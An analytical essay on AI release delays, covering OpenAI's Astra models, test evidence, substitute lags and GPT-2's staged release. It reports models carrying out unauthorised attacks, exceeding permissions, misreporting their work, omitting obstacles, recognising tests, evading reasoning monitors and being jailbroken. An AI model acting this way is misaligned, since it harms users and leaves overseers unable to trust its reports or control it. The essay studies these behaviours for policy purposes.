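Days earlier, Anthropic had said that its most capable models wouldn't need a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Anthropic's models may have been safer, or it may have applied a less strict standard. The two companies did not report results on a common set of tests, so outsiders had no good way to tell which.

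OpenAI published its main evidence on 1 September, when it concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model writes attacks for flaws that are already public. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, staff built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. On this test, Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

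Experts then tested Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and combined them into attacks that took control of the machine. This is much stronger evidence than a benchmark score, because the programs were real and the model completed the task that the threshold describes. However, OpenAI said that its benchmark results reflected the access it gives to approved security users, and that ordinary customers would get less. The company also chose the tests and judged the results itself.

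Later events support the rating. In November OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers a specialised model called GPT-6 Cyber. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, classed as high severity. Mozilla had no reason to exaggerate flaws in its own product. GPT-6 Cyber is a different model from Astra, which OpenAI rated in September, but these findings make a false alarm about Astra look unlikely.

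OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, still rated Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. By then it was settled that the model was dangerous, and the remaining question was whether the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI had tested Astra with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to ignore its restrictions, and reported that it refused 91.5 percent of them, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

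That is a large improvement, but about one request in twelve still got through. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who made ten would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. But the attempts wouldn't be independent, and OpenAI also runs filters outside the model and applies stricter limits to suspicious accounts. The refusal rate alone is therefore not enough to estimate how often a persistent attacker would succeed against the whole system.

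OpenAI also restricted the public version of Astra, which could review code for security problems but not create attacks, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. It reserved advanced security work for a small group of testers and planned to add more defenders through its Daybreak programme. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

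The evidence on Astra's own behaviour was harder to interpret. OpenAI had taken the hardest tasks from the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in and added tempting targets that the models were not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

In AISI's simulations, newer OpenAI models completed unauthorised attacks more often than older ones. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reported that GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack through the software supply chain in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5 in a smaller set of tests. Astra sometimes continued after the instructions made clear that the target was off limits. AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's usual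 safeguards, and noted that the model might have acted differently because it suspected a simulation.

Both results can be accurate. OpenAI had concentrated on teaching Astra to respect explicit restrictions, and its test covered a type of misconduct it already knew about, while AISI tested a different situation. A model can learn to avoid one kind of mistake without learning the general rule, so improvement on a developer's own test is weak evidence of how the model will behave in new situations until somebody else has tested some. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) did include alignment tests by AISI and by Apollo Research, another outside evaluator. OpenAI also revised some of its own alignment tests after the release. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) recorded in the card's change log that it had added Astra's results on the new versions.

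### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, describes two problems. The model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, and in some tests it did not accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted task without checking with the user.

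The new model had these problems but was also less likely than the old one to give up on a difficult task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to get an agent to push through obstacles while keeping it within its permissions. A customer who saw only how many tasks the new model finished would have thought it better than the old one.

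OpenAI said much less about this decision than about the previous one, and its public explanation gave no failure rates. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said the company hadn't publicly stated what it meant by staying within scope and authorisation. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, supported the decision but said the published information didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm.

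Some news reports used evidence about other models instead. Eastern Eye reported AISI's 29.2 percent figure alongside the cancelled release, although AISI had measured it on GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. Coverage also mentioned a training incident on 20 September, in which an agent got around its network restrictions. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* noted that this agent was also a different model. Neither the figure nor the incident is direct evidence about GPT-6.1 Astra.

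The best public evidence that the problem was real is that OpenAI acted against its commercial interest, since a company has little reason to invent a defect in a product it is about to launch. But this doesn't show that the model fell far short of OpenAI's standard, or that the standard was right.

Baronchelli found it peculiar that people were debating the decision at all, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison is fair in that an agent with access to people's files and accounts needs to stop when told. It helps less in deciding how often an agent can fail before the risk is too high, because regulators have agreed ways to test brakes but no comparable standard for agents that exceed their permissions. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield welcomed the hold as a small step and called for government-led regulation.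 Barez wanted independent oversight of how companies make such decisions.

Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the test where a problem appeared doesn't necessarily fix the cause. This is directly relevant to OpenAI's plan, because Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reported that the company would look for the root cause, keep the same base model for later versions and use further training to reward the right behaviour.

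The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, nearly two months after the hold, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on deception about obstacles. The blogger thezvi quoted its main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work.

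One reason OpenAI gave for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra was inaccurate reporting. GPT-6.2 Astra may have been far better in this respect, or only slightly better. Nobody outside OpenAI could use GPT-6.1 Astra, so without figures for it, outsiders can't tell how much the two months achieved.

### What one test result is worth

The developer in the invented example has a simpler problem. Suppose that, before testing, it estimates a 5 percent chance that its model is dangerous enough to hold back. This starting estimate, called the prior, might come from experience with earlier models. The test flags 90 percent of dangerous models and clears 90 percent of harmless ones.

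Among 1,000 such models, 50 would be dangerous, and the test would flag 45 of them and miss 5. It would also wrongly flag 95 of the 950 harmless models and clear the other 855. Of the 140 models flagged, 45 would be dangerous, or about 32 percent. Of the 860 not flagged, 5 would be dangerous, or about 0.6 percent.

After a positive result from a fairly good test, the model is therefore still probably harmless, with a 32 percent chance of being dangerous. If the rule is to hold a model only when it is more likely than not to be dangerous, the developer may release it. If the developer must first show that the chance of danger is below 1 percent, it must hold the model, though a negative result would have cleared it. Whether a 32 percent chance justifies waiting three months depends on the break-even probability, which is the chance of danger at which the expected harm averted equals the loss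 caused by the delay.

The prior probability that a model is dangerous matters as much as the test. If the previous model came close to the threshold, as GPT-5.6 Sol arguably did with its High rating, the developer might put that probability at 50 percent before testing the new one. A positive result then raises it to 90 percent. A negative result lowers it only to 10 percent, so the developer can still truthfully say that it can't rule out danger.

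All of this assumes the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Forkast, a trade news site, reported that Apollo Research found signs of this in 41.1 percent of samples from GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at length. OpenAI observed more such signs in GPT-6.2 Astra. A dangerous model could pass as harmless if it recognised a test and cheated on it, though a model can recognise a test without cheating.

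Suppose dangerous models recognise the test half the time and, when they do, perform exactly as harmless ones would. The test then flags 25 of the 50 dangerous models instead of 45. If dangerous models always recognise the test, the result gives the developer no reason to change its prior.

| Behaviour of a dangerous model | Prior | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
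| Same in tests as in use | 5% | 32% | 0.6% |
| Hides its ability half the time | 5% | 21% | 2.8% |
| Always hides its ability | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Same in tests as in use | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| Hides its ability half the time | 50% | 83% | 36% |

Hiding weakens negative test results more than positive ones. With a 5 percent prior, the chance of danger after a positive result falls by about a third, but the chance of danger after a negative result rises almost fivefold. This is a problem for anyone who wants developers to prove safety, because the proof consists largely of negative results. Suspicion of a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, as AISI recognised, because a model that believes nothing is real may do things it wouldn't do to an actual company.

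Developers have some ways to reduce the problem. They can train the model to do its best on the dangerous task, which makes it harder for the model to hide its ability. They can also make tests resemble ordinary work. OpenAI, according to its card for GPT-6 Astra, tried to forecast misbehaviour by simulating its own staff's coding sessions. Finally, developers can read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, for signs that it suspects a test. But that check is getting weaker. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests, as thezvi noted.

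After one positive result, the hypothetical developer's best next step is a second test of a different kind, such as having outside experts try to break into a well-defended program with the model's help. If the second test is as accurate as the first and their errors are independent, another positive result raises the probability from 32 percent to about 81 percent. If both tests use flaws that the model saw in training, the second adds very little. A hold of a week or two, long enough to run the second test, requires much less evidence than a three-month hold.

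## Evidence that a delay would change the outcome

Even if a second test convinces the developer that its flaw-finding model is dangerous, a three-month hold will prevent no harm if the people who would misuse the model can get the same help elsewhere. To defend the hold, the developer has to find out which tools those people already have and how soon they will get better ones.

### Marginal risk

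Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that anyone assessing an open model should measure its risk against that of its substitutes. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) credits them with this concept, called marginal risk. Kapoor's group was writing about open weights, but the comparison also works for a hosted model.

Suppose that if the developer released its model, criminals would carry out 100 serious break-ins over three months and use the model in 60 of them. If they would have carried out 90 with other tools had the model not been released, the release adds 10 break-ins, although a newspaper could truthfully report that the model played a part in 60.

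In practice, nobody knows the 90, and Zhang notes that the shared baseline such comparisons need is often hard to establish. A developer could compare its model with a search engine, the best free model, or a rival's hosted model and its filters, and each comparison would give a different answer. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, for instance, its open model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, which anyone could already download, did about as well as gpt-oss-120b. The release therefore added little compared with those two models, but it would have added much more if no open models of that standard had existed.

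The baseline also rises over time. If each developer compares its new model with the most dangerous one already available, each can show that its release adds only a little risk. After ten such releases, the total increase may be large, and nobody will have had to justify it. Developers can guard against this by also reporting how the new model compares with a fixed point, such as the tools people had two years earlier.

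The marginal risk of releasing a model depends on who might misuse it, because a delay hinders only people who lack a substitute. Zhang criticises developers for usually leaving their assumptions about attackers unstated, and proposes describing attackers by technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time. Withholding a model does little to hinder a state agency with its own team of hackers, but it may deprive an untrained teenager with a grudge of all the help the model would have given him.

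Defenders also differ in how quickly they can find a substitute for a model. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, its staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Commey recounts that they first tried commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. They finished the job on their own machines with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Hugging Face found a substitute quickly because its business is hosting AI models, but a volunteer who maintains a compression library in their spare time probably would not have found one quickly.

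### How soon substitutes arrive

Most published figures measure how long open models take to match closed ones. According to Zhang, the research institute Epoch AI put this lag at six months to a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeated the estimate. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites another Epoch finding, that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average.

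AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, has the best figures for hacking. AISI gave GLM-5.2, an open-weight model then a month old, five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. The gap had been 6 to 10 months in AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, so defenders now have less time before attackers can download a model with similar abilities.

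Rival companies are closer together. According to CoinGape's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model* (2026), Amodei estimated in November 2026 that only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and that their lead over Chinese companies seldom exceeds six to twelve months. He was explaining how much a six-week delay could harm his company, so he had some reason to stress how small these leads are. A rival's closed model is also a less complete substitute than an open one, because an attacker has to get past its filters and account checks.

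### Why an average lag may not fit one capability

GLM-5.2 is a useful test of these averages because several groups have measured it. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for AI standards, judged its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a general index of model quality and puts GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reported that the security firms Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 level with leading American models at investigating attacks and discovering flaws.

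| What the testers measured | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Simulated attack on a network | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| Overall capabilities | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| General quality index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Investigating attacks and finding flaws | leading US models | little or none |

The last row is closest to what the invented model does. If the security firms are right, and if the invented model is no better at finding flaws than the American models they used for comparison, criminals can already download an adequate substitute and the hold will achieve very little. A developer that relied on the average would have expected half a year of protection.

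The average lag can also be an underestimate. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and the institute warned that its figures don't predict whether open models will make similar jumps. If the developer's model is a jump of that size, competitors may need much longer than usual to catch up. AISI also warned against applying its results to other fields, so the lag in hacking can't be used to estimate the lag in biology.

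All these lags are measured between release dates, but not everyone who can download a model can run it. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, it recommended running the model on at least 64 specialised chips. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the computing power and expertise needed for the largest open models concentrate the risk among well-resourced attackers. Some of this group work for Z.ai, which publishes such models, but the hardware requirement is real. However, people can get around it by paying someone else to run the model. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long attempt at its simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. When DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, the testers asked again.

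The lag may also depend on the decision to release, because Chinese companies learn from American models, partly by training on their answers (distillation). ChinaTalk cites an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that leading US laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese counterparts. That should put them about 13 months ahead, but IFP thinks distillation closes roughly half of that gap. If American companies held each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have nothing newer to copy during that time, and the lag might barely change. Holding the invented model could therefore delay its substitute too.

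This argument is reasonable, but the numbers behind it are uncertain, and ChinaTalk acknowledges that evidence on distillation is scarce. Graphistry's researchers suggested that GLM-5.2 was copied from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, but nobody has proved it. Developers have also been making copying harder by other means, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its protections cut the data that copiers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If that lasts, withholding the model adds less protection against copying. Withholding it also doesn't slow a competitor that reaches the capability through its own research.

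### Commey's model of who gets delayed

Commey combined these considerations in a mathematical model that divides the people a release affects into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries have the resources to look for a substitute when a developer denies them access. Opportunistic adversaries mostly use whatever is cheap and easy to get, so their numbers grow when access is public. Defenders are the many separate maintainers and organisations that protect their own software.

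Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries and defenders each find a substitute at a random time, and that their chance of finding one stays constant while they are still looking. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year, the share still without one after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*), and the average wait is 1/λ years. Rates for separate routes add up, so if adversaries would steal the weights at a rate of 0.25 a year and get a foreign equivalent at a rate of 0.7, their combined rate is 0.95 and their average wait is about 1.05 years. Commey uses baseline rates of 0.95 for adversaries and 0.7 for defenders, who therefore wait about 1.43 years on average.

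To compare the groups over the long run, Commey adds up the time each has the capability under restriction, giving later years less weight. The total is λ/(ρ(λ + ρ)), where ρ is the discount rate and λ is the rate at which the group finds substitutes. At the baseline ρ of 0.35, adversaries get the equivalent of 2.09 years of access and defenders 1.90, out of a maximum of 2.86. The total rises with λ, so restriction gives adversaries an advantage in access exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

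That result is about access and leaves open which policy does less harm. Releasing the model at once adds *q*e^(−λ*t*) to a group's expected capability at time *t*, where *q* is the model's usefulness to that group and λ is the rate at which the group finds substitutes. If the model is equally useful to both groups, release adds more for whichever is slower to find substitutes. In one of Commey's examples, defenders find substitutes much faster than adversaries, and after a year release has added about 3.7 times as much to adversaries' capability as to defenders'. In another, defenders are slower, but the model is five times as useful for attack as for defence, so adversaries still gain more. Opportunistic adversaries find hardly any substitutes on their own, so they gain almost the full value of the model.

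Commey then asks when publishing the weights becomes better than controlling access. Suppose sophisticated adversaries could never find a substitute. Publishing would then cause some net loss, after counting its benefits. Call that loss θ when expressed as a fraction of all the harm these adversaries would do if they had the capability from the start. Under control, a share λ/(λ + ρ) of that harm happens anyway, because they do find substitutes eventually. Once this share is larger than θ, publishing is the better policy. In the simplest version of the model, where harm rises in proportion to capability, the threshold is

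λ* = ρθ/(1 − θ).

With ρ at 0.35 and θ at 0.6, the threshold is 0.525 a year, so publishing is better if adversaries need less than about 1.9 years on average to find a substitute. With θ at 0.8, publishing is better only if that average is less than about 8.6 months. The threshold may not exist. If opportunistic misuse or irreversible losses are severe enough, control is better however quickly sophisticated adversaries find a substitute, and if the benefits of openness are very large, publishing is always better. The threshold usually falls when many independent defenders working with the model achieve more than a few selected ones could.

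For the full comparison, Commey let harm rise faster than capability and tested four policies: controlled access, a defender-first window followed by publication of the weights, immediate publication with safeguards, and immediate publication with minimal restrictions. Commey calculated the best policy for 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Immediate publication with safeguards was best in 43.6 percent of them, the defender-first window in 31.3 percent, controlled access in 18.3 percent, and immediate publication with minimal restrictions in 6.8 percent.

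These figures depend heavily on the range of values allowed for each input, and Commey stresses that they should not be read as odds. Controlled access was best in 7.7 percent of cases when he narrowed the ranges and in 32.3 percent when he widened them, almost the same as the 33.4 percent for safeguarded weights. Within the original ranges, its share rose from 2.5 percent in the quarter of cases with the least opportunistic misuse to 38.2 percent in the quarter with the most. The speed at which adversaries find substitutes made less difference. The share for controlled access fell from 25.3 percent in the slowest quarter to 12.9 percent in the fastest.

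Commey assumed values for the inputs because nobody has measured them. The missing figures he lists include how long each group needs to find a substitute and how many attackers only an easy public release would enable. AISI's lag can't supply these figures, since it compares release dates rather than the people trying to use the models.

Some of the model's assumptions are doubtful too. It treats the groups' searches as independent, but a new open AI model becomes available to all of them on the same day. It also keeps the search rates fixed whatever the developer does, but withholding an AI model would slow the substitutes if ChinaTalk's argument is right. Finally, it models the publishing of weights, while the developer in the invented example plans to keep its weights and sell access, which Commey would class as a form of control. The threshold and the simulation therefore don't apply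 directly to that developer's decision, but the method of working out the delay for each group does.

### The three-month hold, group by group

Suppose the developer estimates that skilled attackers would need 5 months on average to find an adequate substitute, casual attackers 24 months and ordinary defenders 10. If a group's average is *m* months, the share of the group still without the capability at the end of a three-month hold is e^(−3/*m*). The hold delays members of the group by an average of *m*(1 − e^(−3/*m*)) months. The table also shows the average delay from a one-year hold.

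| Group | Average time to a substitute | Still without one after 3 months | Average delay from a 3-month hold | Average delay from a 12-month hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 5 months | 55% | 2.3 months | 4.5 months |
| Casual attackers | 24 months | 88% | 2.8 months | 9.4 months |
| Ordinary defenders | 10 months | 74% | 2.6 months | 7.0 months |

The hold affects casual attackers most, but it also shuts out about three quarters of ordinary defenders for the full three months. By the end, 45 percent of skilled attackers have found a way around it. The hold is well targeted if casual attackers would do most of the damage, for example by breaking into thousands of poorly protected small businesses. If the main worry is a few professional gangs, it delays defenders slightly longer than it delays the gangs.

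The differences between the groups are small for a three-month hold but grow as the hold gets longer. Extending it from three months to twelve delays skilled attackers by only another 2.3 months, but defenders by another 4.4. Anyone proposing a long hold against skilled attackers therefore needs better evidence about substitutes than someone proposing a short one.

Somebody might also publish an equivalent open model that everyone can use. If this would take 12 months on average, the shares in the three rows still without the capability after three months fall to 43, 69 and 58 percent.

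The assumption of a constant chance also affects the result, because open models tend to catch up after a delay and then become available to everyone at once. If the only realistic substitute is an open model due in five months, a three-month hold delays all three groups by the full three months. If that model came out last week, the hold delays only the people who can't run it or pay someone else to run it. The developer should state which routes it has considered, because the same average of five months can describe very different situations.

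The developer can check some of this. It can run the best free models on the same flaws it used to test its own, and it can ask an outside team to reproduce the results without its model and record how long that takes. It can also ask maintainers which tools they have actually tried. These checks won't give a precise average for criminals, but a free model that finds 18 of the 20 flaws would settle the argument about flaw-finding fairly quickly, though not whether that model could also write the attacks.

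### "Someone else will release it anyway"

People who oppose a hold often say that somebody else will release the same thing. This is a good argument if an adequate substitute already exists and the people in question can use it. In Commey's example, a state already has a substitute, so withholding the model takes nothing from the state and may deprive defenders of a tool they need. The hold is then worthwhile only if the casual misuse and irreversible losses it prevents outweigh what the defenders lose.

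Often people mean only that a substitute will exist later. In that case the hold works until the substitute arrives, so its usefulness depends on how long that takes. A rival release expected in six months doesn't undermine the case for a three-month hold, and might even strengthen it if maintainers could use the time to repair the worst flaws before the rival's model comes out.

Forecasts about rivals can also be used to argue against any delay, however short, if they include no figure. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian countries, or else those countries will pull ahead. Qian quotes this passage in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and describes asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough. None had a clear answer. A forecast with a figure, such as four months for hacking,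 leaves room for a shorter delay.

The argument that others will release anyway is weakest when every developer relies on it. Suppose three companies have similar models and would each prefer to wait, but each expects the other two to go ahead. All three release, and each can say afterwards that it was right about the others, although no substitute was available until one of them released. thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, criticised Amodei's January 2026 essay for affirming a commitment to the race and saying flatly that others will go ahead regardless. A chief executive who predicts what the industry will do is partly predicting his own company's decision.

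The argument also applies better to misuse than to a model's own misconduct. A criminal picks whichever tool is available, so one more tool may change little. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it went beyond its permissions. Releasing it would have caused more accidents, except among customers who would otherwise have used an equally faulty rival.

### Clauses tied to competitors

Some developers have written the argument into their safety policies. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

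This is close to the valid form of the argument because it depends on something a rival has already done that outsiders can see. But it compares the rival's model with OpenAI's by whole risk category. A rival's model could count as High in hacking because it is good at breaking into networks, and still be no substitute for one that finds unknown flaws in browsers.

Anthropic's policy of February 2026 instead makes pausing depend on the company's position in the race. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If two evenly matched companies both followed this rule, neither would ever have to pause or show that a substitute for the dangerous capability existed, however dangerous their models became. The rule still allows a pause. Anthropic postponed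 a training run by at least six weeks in late 2026 even though its chief executive thought his American rivals were only a few months away.

Both clauses address a real problem. A company that keeps burdensome safeguards while everyone uses a rival's unprotected model prevents little harm. A better clause would require the company to name the capability and the people who could now get it elsewhere, and would let it relax only the safeguards that had become pointless as a result.

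### Whether restraint spreads

A delay can also change the outcome by changing what rivals do. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". He says that when Anthropic hires someone who was attracted by one of its safety practices, he asks the new employee to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

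Amodei's best example is Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which ties stricter safeguards to a model's measured risk. In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, he said that Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy and that the others followed within months. More recently, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access like that of its employees. A White House accord later advocated similar steps for the whole industry. Other companies did adopt scaling policies, but they may have had their own reasons, and Amodei is not a neutral witness to his own company's influence.

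Publishing a policy costs much less than holding back a product, and in the same talk Amodei gave a less encouraging example of an actual delay. Anthropic could arguably have released a chatbot shortly before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, but it chose to wait, partly because it didn't want to start a race. ChatGPT's launch started one anyway, and by Amodei's account the decision to wait had real commercial consequences for Anthropic. He says the decision set the company's culture, but it didn't hold back the industry for long.

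Amodei doesn't claim that setting an example is enough. He writes that commercial competition creates a strong race to the bottom, and his plan relies on agreements among companies, with government support, for the steps that no company can take alone. Someone who defends a three-month hold by its influence on rivals should therefore say which rival is likely to respond, how, and by when. Otherwise, it is safer to treat any influence as a possible bonus and ask whether the hold would be worthwhile if no rival followed.

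### When the least cautious developer decides

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a related problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Several well-meaning people can each do something that affects everyone. Each has to estimate whether the action would do more good than harm, and each may be wrong. If any one of them can go ahead alone, the person with the most optimistic estimate decides for the whole group.

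Suppose a release would be harmful, and each developer with such a model has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The chance of a harmful release is 10 percent with one developer, about 41 percent (1 − 0.9⁵) with five who judge independently, and 65 percent with ten. The risk grows with the number of developers who could make the mistake, even if none of them is reckless, and a single mistake is permanent if the weights are open.

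Bostrom and his co-authors suggest several remedies. The people involved can share their evidence before anyone acts, or defer to the majority or to an institution they all accept. Even someone acting alone can demand more evidence before acting, because the person who goes ahead is usually the one who has overestimated the benefits.

The arithmetic assumes that the developers' errors are independent. If all five use the same flawed test, they will tend to be wrong together, and the chance of a harmful release stays closer to 10 percent. The real chance could also be higher than the calculated one, because a developer that needs revenue this quarter may release a model it suspects is dangerous. The problem reverses when everyone has a veto, because the most pessimistic person then decides, and the group may block a release that would have done more good than harm.

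The unilateralist's curse gives a developer a reason to release its model and a reason to hold it back. Someone less careful may release an equivalent, which would make holding back useless. But a developer that decides to release may itself be the one making the mistake. Which reason should weigh more depends on what the other developers know and what they have done so far. If none of them has a comparable model, holding back will work until one of them does. If two rivals have had equivalent models for months and have released neither, the prediction that someone else will release one has so far been false, and the developer should find out why they are waiting before it releases its own.

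## Using the time: staged release and early access for defenders

If no rival has released an equivalent model, a three-month hold will keep the hypothetical flaw-finding model away from some attackers. The developer still has to say what people will do in those three months that they couldn't do as well after the release. Repairing software qualifies, because a repair protects only the users who install it before an attack. But people could usually write a report on the model's social effects just as well after the release.

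In a staged release, a developer gives successive groups access to a model, or releases successively stronger versions, and decides at each step whether to continue. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019. Anthropic gave defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters trained on text from eight million web pages. Given an opening sentence, GPT-2 could write several plausible paragraphs, although it often took a few tries to get a good sample and the model sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that OpenAI was withholding the full model, the dataset and the training code because it feared people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce abusive posts,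 spam and phishing messages. OpenAI published a version less than a tenth of the size and called the decision an "experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from software security.

OpenAI wrote that some researchers could already reproduce its results. It hoped that withholding the model would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the implications. In May it adopted staged release and began sharing the two largest versions with selected partners. It took nearly nine months to publish all four sizes.

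| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model | OpenAI's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Feared misuse of the full model |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Many others could already train a similar model |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Had found useful applications and no malicious ones |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Saw no strong evidence of misuse, and little gain in credibility over the August version |

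The partners measured some of the risks that OpenAI had only listed. Researchers at Cornell University showed people news articles written by GPT-2, and 72 percent of one group found them credible, compared with 83 percent for real articles from the New York Times. A person had picked out some of the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. In a later comparison of sizes, readers gave the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, the August version 6.72 and the May version 6.07. The small gain over the August version made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. Staged release makes such measurements possible, but a developer should compare each version with a fixed starting point as well as with the previous version.

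Other partners, at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, trained GPT-2 further on four extremist ideologies and showed it could then write propaganda for them. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95 percent of the full model's text, but the company had estimated in August that a working system would probably need at least 99.9 percent accuracy. A detector that wrongly flagged 5 percent of genuine posts, for instance, would flag 50,000 in every million. After nine months of work, OpenAI still thought detection had to be combined with human judgement and other information about where a text came from.

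OpenAI found people discussing GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. That doesn't show that the delay prevented misuse, because criminals may have seen little use for text generators in 2019. In that case, releasing the full model in February would have done no harm either. The company also acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat.

Meanwhile, other groups were replicating GPT-2. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five that had succeeded, none of which had published the full-size version. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would release his on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He later changed his mind, as OpenAI recorded in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). Two master's students at Brown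 University did publish theirs. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing and stressed that the students had no previous experience with language models.

The Brown model was available by the end of August, so OpenAI's hold on the full model restricted access for a little over six months. In November the company acknowledged that others had released larger models since the summer. It had kept to its schedule anyway, to give other developers an example of a complete staged release.

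EFF, an American digital rights group, had objected from the start to the comparison with responsible disclosure, in which a researcher who finds a software flaw keeps it secret until the maker has fixed it, and then publishes. Nobody could fix society's vulnerability to fake news like that, and OpenAI had given no date or plan for releasing the model. EFF thought the danger would grow during the delay, because powerful institutions would build their own versions and the public would learn little about them. It also complained that journalists had used the full model before academics could, and asked OpenAI to give researchers access. OpenAI's partnerships later met part of that request.

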